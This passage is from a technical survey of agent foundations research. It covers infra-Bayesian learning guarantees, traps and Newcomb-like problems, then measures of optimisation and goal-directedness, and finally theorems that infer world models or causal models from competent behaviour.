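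Both papers still assume that at least one of the learner's laws is true. This is much weaker than realisability, since a true law may specify very little about the environment. Kosoy leaves open the case in which every law is false, and reports that the usual methods do not seem to work there.

### How much the guarantees cover

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees "pretty weak", because the absurd policy from the bandit example can still satisfy them. Suppose a rainy day brings a loss of 10, a sunny day none, and touching a hot stove a loss of 1. An agent touches the stove every day while sun and rain alternate, and stops for good once the pattern breaks. Each of its laws only restricts the chance of rain to a fixed range. If a law lets Murphy choose the weather freely, Murphy prefers rain every day, because the agent then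 loses 10 a day, compared with an average of 6 in alternating weather, including the burns. If a law limits Murphy's choice, chance soon breaks the pattern. The policy therefore has low regret under all these laws, but if the weather really does alternate, the agent burns its hand every day.

Partial laws can rule out some faults of this kind. Suppose it rains on exactly the square-free days, about 61% of all days, and the agent touches the stove while this pattern lasts. Under a simple law, it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9, but it may rain on the other 67%. If it rained on all of those, the agent would lose 6.7 a day. Under the square-free pattern, it loses 6.1 a day to rain and 1 to the stove, so Murphy would now choose that pattern, and a policy with this fault has high regret. A law thus protects the agent in worlds that the law only partly describes. Some classical regret bounds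 also allow for an imperfect model, but Appel and Kosoy point out that they typically require the model to be nearly right in every state. But an infra-Bayesian agent still needs laws that account for nearly all the good things that happen to it, and nobody has shown that a set of laws small enough for a real agent can do this.

In reply, Kosoy argues that any agent able to learn must sometimes explore, and that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. The critic answers that an agent which has burned its hand many times is no longer exploring, and that good weather should not make it disregard what it has learned. Kosoy is probably right about the algorithms people would build, but then the reassurance comes from the algorithm, not the regret bound. Kosoy also considered a stricter requirement, that the agent's policy should converge to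 one that stays optimal when a little noise is added. This requirement is inconsistent, because two laws can both be true yet share no optimal policy.

### Traps

All these results assume that no early mistake is irreversible. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, choosing "left" as the first action gives the best possible reward forever, and choosing "right" gives the worst; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. Every policy, even a random one, has at least a 50% chance of getting the worst reward forever in at least one of these environments, so no policy can have low regret in both. An action with such irreversible consequences is called a trap.

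Infra-Bayesianism inherits this problem, since an ordinary environment is a law that leaves nothing unspecified. Its learning theorems typically exclude traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. This assumption fails in the real world, most obviously because agents can die. An agent can still use its prior to judge which risk looks smaller, but it cannot safely learn whether the prior was right.

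### Newcomb's problem and environments that depend on the policy

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A perfect predictor has put in the million if and only if it forecast that you would take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

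The standard model cannot represent this predictor because its environments respond to the agent's actions, not to the policy behind them. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* solves this by making the forecast part of the environment's hidden state. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which policy the predictor forecast. If the agent acts against the forecast, that branch is contradictory and its probability becomes 0. The theory therefore uses sets of incomplete distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Losses range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the agent minimises its worst-case expected loss. A contradictory branch adds no loss, so the worst case excludes it wherever a consistent branch is worse.

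| Agent's policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1 million, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. If it faces the problem repeatedly and its hypotheses include this one, it must learn to take one box to keep its regret low.

An evidential agent that is certain the forecast is right makes the same choice, but the two agents choose differently in "counterfactual mugging". A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it forecasts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the evidential agent refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies. If losing $100 is a loss of 1 and gaining $10,000 is a loss of 0, then getting nothing is a loss of 0.99. The worst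 expected loss is 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. The secret-bit problem, which logical inductors cannot yet solve, has the same structure.

The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would, but the predictor forecasts that it wouldn't. The second box is then empty, so the agent never gets the chance to contradict the forecast. The worst case is therefore an empty second box under every policy, and the agent sees no advantage in a policy of leaving the $1,000 in the first box.

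*Formalizing Newcombian problems* proves that an infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy in the long run under a condition called pseudocausality. The condition rules out any worse policy that differs from the best one only in situations the worse policy never encounters. A little noise can restore the condition. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, a false forecast has less than a 1% chance of going uncontradicted for 500 rounds, so the agent eventually learns to take one box.

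### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The laws above still concern actions and observations, which presupposes a boundary between agent and world. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes this boundary. Its hypotheses describe the outputs of programs and the physical state of the universe together, and the bridge transform identifies which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a screen shows the thousandth digit of π, which the agent does not know. If the agent's hypothesis is that the screen would show a 3 if the digit were 3, a 4 if it were 4, and so on, then something in the universe is computing the digit. Asking whether the universe computes the digit only makes sense if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. When the answer is already certain, as with 2+2, the bridge transform always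 gives the result that the universe is running the program that computes it.

The agent locates itself by working out where the universe runs the agent's program. Its hypotheses can therefore include the possibility that an anvil stops that program, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot.

The theory also proposes a test of whether a program is an agent, and with what utility function. For a program $G$ that the universe runs and a candidate utility function $U$, the score is roughly

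$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi[\pi\text{ achieves at least as much }U\text{ as }G]},$$

where $\pi$ is a policy drawn at random. If one policy in a million does as well as $G$, and $U$ takes 12 bits to describe, the score is about 250. A high score means that $G$ is much better at achieving $U$ than chance would explain, given how simple $U$ is. This deals with the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A function made to reward exactly what $G$ does would make $G$ look very successful, but it would take about as many extra bits to describe as it gained.

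The utility functions in this theory must obey a monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. If minds are computations, an agent with such a utility function could not prefer an empty universe to one that contains only a mind in agony. Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said every known solution required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. The conflict matters for alignment because the test is meant to identify what people want, and people often want suffering not to happen.

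## Optimisation measured in bits

Kosoy and Appel's test for agency depends on how rarely a random policy would achieve a goal as well as the observed program does. Researchers have also tried to measure this kind of success directly, without first finding a program or its utility function. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) describes optimisation as steering a system into a smaller region of its possible states. Altair wants a definition that gives sensible answers for a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, a gas at equilibrium and biological evolution. Such a definition might help researchers tell whether a trained machine-learning system contains an optimiser.

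A ball and a thermostat are good test cases because most people would say that a thermostat has something like a goal and a ball does not. Suppose the ball can start at any of 1,024 positions in a valley and always ends at the lowest. Suppose also that a room without heating or cooling is equally likely to settle at any of 64 temperatures, half a degree apart, from 4°C to 35.5°C, and that a thermostat holds it at 20°C.

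### The share of outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible outcomes and $y$ is the actual one, then

$$\text{optimisation power}=-\log_2\frac{|\{y'\in\mathcal Y: y'\succeq y\}|}{|\mathcal Y|}.$$

Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If lower is better, the ball reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits. The thermostat reaches the best of 64, which is 6 bits. If it left the room half a degree too warm, three of the 64 temperatures would be at least as good, and the score would drop to 4.4 bits.

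These numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default distribution, which can represent our beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts. If mild weather would leave the room at 20°C half the time anyway, the thermostat scores only 1 bit. The numbers also depend on whose preferences we use. A heater jammed on full, which drives the room to 35.5°C every time, scores 6 bits if warmer is better and 0.02 bits if the aim is 20°C. Strong optimisation of a proxy can likewise score high on the proxy and low on the intended goal.

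If we choose the preferences after the event, we can make anything look like optimisation. Thirty coin flips produce some sequence, and a mind that wanted that sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of what happens next, and that no description without goals should do better. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough. Describing a system by its goals becomes useful when we can disturb it so much that we can't predict its next steps, but can still predict where it will end up. By this standard, the ball is not an optimiser to anyone who understands gravity. Humans might not be optimisers either, to a mind that could predict our brains as we predict machinery. Yudkowsky accepts this, because the standard concerns what an observer knows.

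A commenter on the post found a flaw in using the score as evidence of an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see an outcome that scores 10. Chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries, yet the outcome is evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done better. To use an outcome as evidence, we have to compare how probable it is with an optimiser and without one. Another commenter objected that the score ignores the number of attempts. A search that finds a design immediately gets the same score as one that tries a million designs to find it. Yudkowsky's measure concerns results rather than effort, so this is more a limit on its use than a mistake. But a single score can't distinguish skill from luck, since a broken thermostat also gets 6 bits if the room happens to settle at 20°C.

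### Convergence despite disturbance

Disturbing the room would reveal that the thermostat is broken. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses such disturbances to define optimisation. An optimising system tends to evolve from a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Builders working from a blueprint are another example, because if somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. By contrast, a satellite nudged off its orbit has no tendency to return.

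The ball in the valley is an optimising system by this definition. It still ends at the bottom if we move or push it, but it would stop rolling if we turned it into a cube, and a barrier would block it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint treats the two systems as differing in degree.

The thermostat and its room are also an optimising system, which recovers from an open window but not from a cut wire. Two of Flint's other measures distinguish this system from the ball in the valley. *Duality* is the extent to which we can tell the part that optimises from the part it acts on. The thermostat is clearly distinct from the air in the room, but the ball and valley have no separate part that optimises. *Retargetability* is whether a small change can give the system a different target.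 A small turn of the dial makes the room settle at 18°C instead, but no small change will make the ball settle halfway up the slope. A robot is also retargetable, because changing a few memory registers can change its goal.

This definition sensibly excludes some of Altair's other cases. A bottle cap keeps water in a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise reach, so it could score many bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But if the water spills, the cap does not bring it back, so the bottle is not an optimising system. A gas returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, but nearly every arrangement of its molecules counts as equilibrium, so the target set isn't small. But Flint gives no threshold for "small", so the definition needs a measure like Yudkowsky's to quantify how much optimisation has taken place.

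Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so it needs no boundary between agent and world and avoids the dualism that critics find in AIXI. It also covers much more than agents. A tree counts, although no part of it optimises another part. The jammed heater counts too, with 35.5°C as its target. The definition identifies a system's target, but not whether anything in the system represents that target.

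### Entropy and description length

A third approach measures how much a process reduces entropy. If we don't know where the ball starts, its position has 10 bits of entropy at first and none once it reaches the bottom. The entropy of the room's temperature falls from 6 bits to none. The entropy of the valley and the air around the ball rises to compensate, and Landauer's limit sets a minimum on the heat released when a process erases information.

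| System | Yudkowsky's bits | Entropy removed | Flint's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley, lower is better | 10 | 10 | Optimising, hard to retarget |
| Thermostat, 20°C is best | 6 | 6 | Optimising, easy to retarget |
| Jammed heater, 20°C is best | 0.02 | 6 | Optimising, with target 35.5°C |

Entropy reduction needs no preference ordering, so it cannot distinguish the thermostat from the jammed heater. It also measures change in a distribution rather than the quality of an outcome. If we know the room starts at 10°C, the entropy of its temperature is already zero, so warming it to 20°C removes 0 bits.

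John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, showed in 2021 exactly what entropy leaves out. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states, so that a state with probability $m(x)$ takes $-\log_2 m(x)$ bits. For any utility function $u$ on finitely many states, define an imaginary probability distribution

$$m(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x 2^{u(x)}.$$

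A state then takes $\log_2 Z-u(x)$ bits to describe. Since $Z$ is a constant, an agent that maximises expected utility is also minimising the expected length of this description. If $r$ is the actual distribution of states, the expected length has two parts:

$$\mathbb E_r[-\log_2 m(x)]=H(r)+\mathrm{KL}(r\Vert m).$$

The first part is the entropy of the world, and the second is its distance from the distribution that represents the goal.

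Suppose the thermostat's utility falls by 1 for every half-degree away from 20°C. Then $Z$ is about 3, and a room at 20°C takes 1.6 bits to describe. A room that is equally likely to be half a degree too warm or half a degree too cold takes 2.6 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy. The jammed heater's room takes 32.6 bits, all of which come from being far from the goal, since its temperature is perfectly predictable and so has no entropy.

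The identity describes what a perfect optimiser would do with a utility function we already have. It holds for every utility function, including ones nobody would call a goal, so we cannot use it to test whether a system is an optimiser. If utility has no upper limit, for example because every extra paperclip is worth 1, $Z$ is infinite and every state has an infinitely long description. The differences between states are still finite, so we can compare one number of paperclips with another.

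### How far a goal helps to predict behaviour

We can test whether a system has a particular goal by measuring how well that goal predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

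The measure starts with a candidate utility function, and needs a forecast of how something pursuing that utility would behave. Since a goal-directed system may still be clumsy, MacDermott and colleagues make one forecast for each level of competence. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, they pick the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

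$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[u\mid s,a]}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0 the policy picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. MEG is the predictive advantage of the best of these forecasts over a random guess among $n$ actions, added up over all the system's decisions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\log_2\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log_2\tfrac1n\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

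For example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast gives that move a probability of 80%. The average surprise is then 0.72 bits per move, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. A random policy scores 0, and so does any system scored on something it cannot affect. But a system that always picks the *worst* action scores as highly as one that always picks the best, since $\beta$ can be negative. A thermostat wired backwards would therefore get the maximum score for pursuing 20°C. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score.

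The experiments used a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal square beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. As the researchers made the agent's policy more random, its score fell towards 0. When they instead enlarged the goal area and kept the policy optimal, the score for the actual reward also fell, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The score for that function stayed high, since the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

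They also proved a theorem about instrumental goals. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to wait until next week to find evidence of a long-term goal, but can't tell from tomorrow's state alone whether the agent wants that state for its own sake.

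MEG avoids the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but only if the candidate goals exclude the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

MEG has two further limits that matter for alignment. It measures prediction only in the situations that the system actually meets. In Langosco and colleagues' video game, for example, MEG could not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end until someone moved the coin. MEG also compares a goal only with random behaviour. If we treat the ball's direction of travel as a decision, the goal of being low predicts each move perfectly and scores a full bit. MEG does not include Yudkowsky's requirement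 that no goal-free explanation should do better, which would exclude this case.

### What one observed bit can buy

None of these measures reflects the fact that the thermostat has to sense the temperature, while the ball senses nothing. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that, under some conditions, we can infer from a reduction in entropy how much a controller must have observed. They gave a simpler proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

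Let $X$ be the initial state of a system, $A$ the controller's action and $Y$ the final state. A blind controller picks its action without any information about $X$ (engineers call this open-loop control). Let $B$ be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve, starting from any distribution of initial states. Then every controller satisfies

$$H(X)-H(Y)\le B+I(X;A),$$

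where $I(X;A)$ is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each bit that the controller observes therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what a blind controller could achieve.

The proof takes four steps. First, consider only the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action $a$. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes $a$ would do, except that the initial states have the distribution $P(X\mid a)$. The definition of $B$ covers every initial distribution, so

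$$H(X\mid a)-H(Y\mid a)\le B.$$

Second, averaging over the actions gives $H(X\mid A)-H(Y\mid A)\le B$. Third, $H(Y)\ge H(Y\mid A)$ because knowing the action cannot increase average uncertainty, so $H(X\mid A)-H(Y)\le B$. Finally, adding $I(X;A)=H(X)-H(X\mid A)$ to both sides gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate it with a single bit that the controller can only flip or leave alone. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Flipping it blindly doesn't change these odds, so a blind controller removes no entropy. Blind flipping never lowers the entropy of a biased bit either, so $B=0$. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip the bit whenever it is 1, so that it always ends as 0. This controller has observed 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy.

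If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the same strategy leaves the bit at 1 in 10% of cases. The final entropy is 0.47 bits, so the controller removes 0.53 bits. The sensor's reading provides the same amount of information about the initial state, so the controller removes as much entropy as its information allows. If the bit instead started at 0 in 80% of cases, the sensor would provide 0.36 bits of information, but the controller would remove only 0.25 bits of entropy.

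The theorem lets an outsider infer that a system uses information without looking inside it. *Proof Explained*, a commentary on the theorem, gives an example in which the state is a string of five bits and the action is a guess at that string. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with some other string at random. Here $B$ is again 0. Suppose a policy sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, it guesses correctly half the time and reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 3.48. An observer can conclude that its actions carry at least 1.52 bits about the state, though they actually carry 4. If the observer instead starts the system only from strings that end in 1, the policy always succeeds, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the bound is exact.

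The same example shows why $B$ has to cover every initial distribution. If the string is equally likely to be 01111 or 11111, a blind controller guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. A controller that sees which string it is removes the 1 bit of entropy, so a single observed bit improves the result by 3.48 bits. The theorem would therefore be false if the baseline used only the actual initial distribution.

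For the ball, $B$ is at least 10 bits because the valley alone removes that many, so the theorem does not require the ball to observe anything. For a thermostat, $B$ depends on the equipment. If the controller can only shift the temperature up or down by some number of degrees, whatever the temperature was, a blind shift leaves the entropy unchanged, so a thermostat that removes 6 bits must have observed 6 bits. But if the heater has a setting that drives every room to 35.5°C, a blind controller can remove all 6 bits by leaving it on. $B$ is then 6 bits, and the theorem does not require even a perfect thermostat to sense anything.

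The theorem also covers only a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out. Nor does it guarantee that a policy with information about the state will do well. In the guessing game, a policy that always guessed the opposite of the string would carry 5 bits about the state but never guess right.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

A low-entropy outcome need not be the one anybody wanted, as the heater's blind setting shows. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one observed bit can unlock, and *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* reports that the answer is "arbitrarily many".

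Wentworth measured control by assigning the controller a random target and calculating how much information the outcome gives about it. Suppose a machine displays any million-bit message the user enters, provided the user also enters the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise displays only zeros. A user who has to guess the password has one chance in $2^{50}$ of being right, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. A user who has seen the password can display any message, so observing 50 bits gives that user a million bits of control.

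This doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. A user who guesses blindly will almost certainly get a display of all zeros, so the display already has almost no entropy. A user who knows the password and wants a particular message also gets a display with no entropy, so the two users do about equally well by the entropy measure. By Yudkowsky's measure, the second user has achieved one specific outcome out of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, while the first has achieved nothing unless all zeros happened to be the target.

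*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* replies that observation has such leverage only when the world is already set up to allow it, as when somebody has built a lock. It leaves open whether natural laws could produce anything similar by themselves. This makes the example less surprising, but AI systems will operate in a world full of locks that people have built, and a stolen password gives a thief access to far more data than the password itself contains. Knowledge of how the world works has similar leverage. It takes few bits to specify which catalyst turns nitrogen into ammonia, and people can use that knowledge to make fertiliser by the tonne. The theorem's mutual information doesn't count this knowledge, because it measures information about the state of the world, not its laws.

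### Steering towards a chosen distribution

*Proof Explained* lists restating the theorem for expected utility, with the gain in utility in place of the loss of entropy, as an open problem. The obvious attempt uses as its baseline the largest gain that a blind controller could achieve from any initial distribution. This fails because a blind controller could start from the state where the largest gain is available and take the action that produces it. Every other gain in expected utility is an average of gains from single states and actions, so no controller could beat this baseline however much it observed, and the bound would never imply that a controller had observed anything.

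In August 2026 a fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the foundations of agency, proved a version that replaces entropy with distance from a goal. OpenAI's models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the proofs. Here the goal is a probability distribution $G$ over outcomes, and $X$ is all the information that the policy could use. The policy's loss is the average, over situations, of the KL divergence between the goal and the outcomes that the policy produces:

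$$L(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(G\,\Vert\,P_\pi(Y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The baseline is no longer the best blind controller on the easiest starting states. It is a blurred copy $\bar\pi$ of the policy itself, which sees only some limited information $Z$ and takes each action as often, given $Z$, as the original does. In the simplest case $Z$ is nothing at all. The theorem then has the form

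$$L(\bar\pi)-L(\pi)\le I(A;X\mid Z)+C\sqrt{L(\pi)},$$

where $I(A;X\mid Z)$ is the information about $X$ in the policy's actions beyond what $Z$ provides, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how the situations are distributed. The theorem assumes a single step and finitely many situations, actions and outcomes. Both the policy and the world may behave randomly.

If the policy achieves its goal perfectly, $L(\pi)=0$ and the last term disappears. The proof of this case uses the fact that the outcome depends on the policy only through its actions. In each situation, blurring the policy therefore shifts the outcomes by no more than it shifts the actions, as measured by KL divergence. The average shift in the actions is exactly $I(A;X\mid Z)$. For imperfect policies, reducing the loss by a factor of 100 reduces the last term only by a factor of 10.

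Suppose it rains half the time, and someone has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is not. By this measure, a person who cannot see the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Anyone who always gets it right must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem implies nothing here, because the person could make failure certain by staying at home, and an outcome that is certain has no entropy even if it is a failure.

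In the password example, a user who wants a particular message and must guess the password has a loss of 50 bits. Perfect success therefore requires at least 50 bits of observation, the length of the password. The ratio of observation to optimisation is again one bit to one bit, because the loss measures how much likelier the goal has become, and the length of the message no longer matters.

The goal can also be a high-entropy distribution. In many poker positions, the best strategy is to raise, call and fold with fixed probabilities, since opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Under a measure based on entropy reduction, that unpredictability would count as failure.

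A further advantage is that one can calculate the smallest loss possible with only the information $Z$. The calculation starts with all actions equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of those that contribute most to the desired outcomes. It works for any "fair" goal, meaning that whenever the goal calls for an outcome, some action makes that outcome possible. Before testing any policy, an evaluator can use this old statistical method to work out how much information perfect success would require. The Touchette–Lloyd baseline is usually harder to calculate because it involves every possible initial distribution.

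The new loss still differs from expected utility. Someone who always takes the umbrella is right half the time, like the coin-tosser, but has an infinite loss because the desired outcome never happens in dry weather. The measure therefore suits goals that a system should have some chance of achieving in every situation. It would be a poor measure of a system that sensibly gives up on rare, hopeless cases.

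Like the original theorem, this one sets a minimum on the information a policy must have about the current situation, and a very simple device can meet it. A metal strip that bends as the room warms carries information about the temperature without any model of heat. Restricting a policy's actions could test whether it has a model. Suppose a machine reliably solves a Rubik's cube, and we stop it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect, so a machine with a model of the cube would still succeed, but in more moves. If it got stuck, its earlier success would have come from something less than a model of the cube.

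## Theorems that find a world model in competent behaviour

Several theorems are attempts to identify which kinds of success require a world model. The oldest is by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Their 1970 paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title influenced control theory, biology and cognitive science, but the theorem they proved is much weaker than the title suggests.

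### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulators always respond to the same state with the same action. Such a regulator's behaviour is a function from states to actions, which they count as a model of the system.

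The theorem therefore doesn't cover every good regulator. If two actions lead to the same outcome, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them does just as well, but its behaviour is not a function of the state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the theorem excludes these regulators as "unnecessarily complex". The function may also be constant, a weakness Wentworth discussed in 2021. For example, the jammed heater is a good regulator because it leaves no entropy in the outcome, so its one unvarying action counts as a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's standard.

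Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. Their agent has internal states, each of which determines an action. Its next internal state depends on the current one and the latest sensor reading. An observer chooses a set $G$ of acceptable combinations of internal state $x$ and environment state $y$. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief about which environment states are possible:

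$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

These beliefs change consistently, meaning that if the agent considers the actual state possible, it will still do so after it acts, receives a reading and updates.

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor responds only at those two limits, turning the heater on at 19°C and off at 25°C. The internal state "on" then amounts to a belief that the room is between 19°C and 24°C, and "off" to a belief that it is between 20°C and 25°C. After one step of heating, the room must be between 20°C and 25°C. If the sensor doesn't respond, the room must be between 20°C and 24°C, which is within the belief for "on", and the thermostat stays in that state. If the sensor does respond, the room is at 25°C, and the thermostat switches to "off",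 whose belief includes that temperature.

This theorem holds for every good regulator because it allows trivial models. The jammed heater has only one internal state, so it has one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simple robots can perform tasks with no apparent model. The theorem also covers an animal that regulates only its own body temperature, and an observer can still describe that animal as having beliefs about its surroundings. But the beliefs depend on the observer's choice of $G$ and $R$, so two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

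Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Under certain assumptions, a controller that cancels a persistent disturbance must contain a process that reproduces it. For example, to hold a ship steady against waves that repeat every ten seconds, a stabiliser needs a component with the same ten-second rhythm. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model in this setting as a map $\mu$ from the states of one system onto those of another that keeps the two in step. If $f$ moves the disturbance forward by one step and $g$ does the same for the controller, then $\mu(f(y))=g(\mu(y))$. Once the controller has settled, it runs on its own and makes no real use of its sensors. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the principle's usual assumptions hard to justify.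 The principle also requires the controller to observe the whole of the machine it controls, which limits its relevance to robots and animals.

### What a doctor's choices reveal about causes

Neither result implies that a capable agent knows its environment in any detail. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches that conclusion by using a harder test of competence. The agent must make good decisions even after someone intervenes in the environment, though it knows what the intervention was. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that passes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

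Suppose a doctor must choose one of two painkillers to give to a whole ward. Painkiller A works only on patients with inflammation, and painkiller B only on patients without it. Some patients have an infection, which may affect inflammation. Researchers can alter both conditions but can observe only which painkiller the doctor prescribes. They know the doctor wants to relieve as many patients as possible.

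The researchers first cure everyone's infection. The doctor prescribes B, so the share $p$ of patients with inflammation must be below one half. To find its exact value, the researchers cure each patient's infection with probability $q$ and otherwise induce inflammation. The doctor knows $q$, and switches from A to B when exactly half the patients have inflammation:

$$qp+(1-q)=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{2q}.$$

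If the doctor switches at $q=0.625$, then $p=0.2$. The researchers repeat this after giving everyone the infection, and again after leaving the infection alone.

| What researchers do with probability $q$ | What they do otherwise | Value of $q$ at the switch | Share with inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure the infection | Induce inflammation | 0.625 | 20% |
| Cause the infection | Remove inflammation | 0.714 | 70% |
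| Leave patients alone | Induce inflammation | 0.769 | 35% |

Infection raises the share of patients with inflammation from 20% to 70%, so an arrow runs from infection to inflammation. No arrow runs back, because these graphs contain no loops. If nothing else causes both conditions, 30% of patients must have the infection to make the overall share with inflammation 35%, since $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.2=0.35$. The doctor's choices have revealed the whole causal model. With more variables, the researchers would leave one free and hold the rest fixed, then change the fixed ones in turn. The free variable responds only to its direct causes, so this finds every arrow that leads to it.

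If the doctor's decisions are imperfect, the model recovered from them contains errors. Richens and Everitt prove that when the doctor's regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. The method then misses some weak causes, but it never adds a false arrow. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden variables. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options, the method found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

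The proof assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter the environment. A painkiller, for example, changes how patients feel but not whether they have an infection or inflammation. The assumption suits a system that labels images, but not a robot or most other reinforcement learners. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these agents. The competence test is also demanding, because the doctor must choose well under every mixture of interventions, including giving everyone the infection. An agent that can cope with fewer changes may know only part of the causal model.

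Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such intervention. The same model works for any other utility function that depends on the same variables. Training a system to do one task under many conditions could therefore give it the knowledge to pursue goals that nobody trained it for.

### Long goals and transition probabilities

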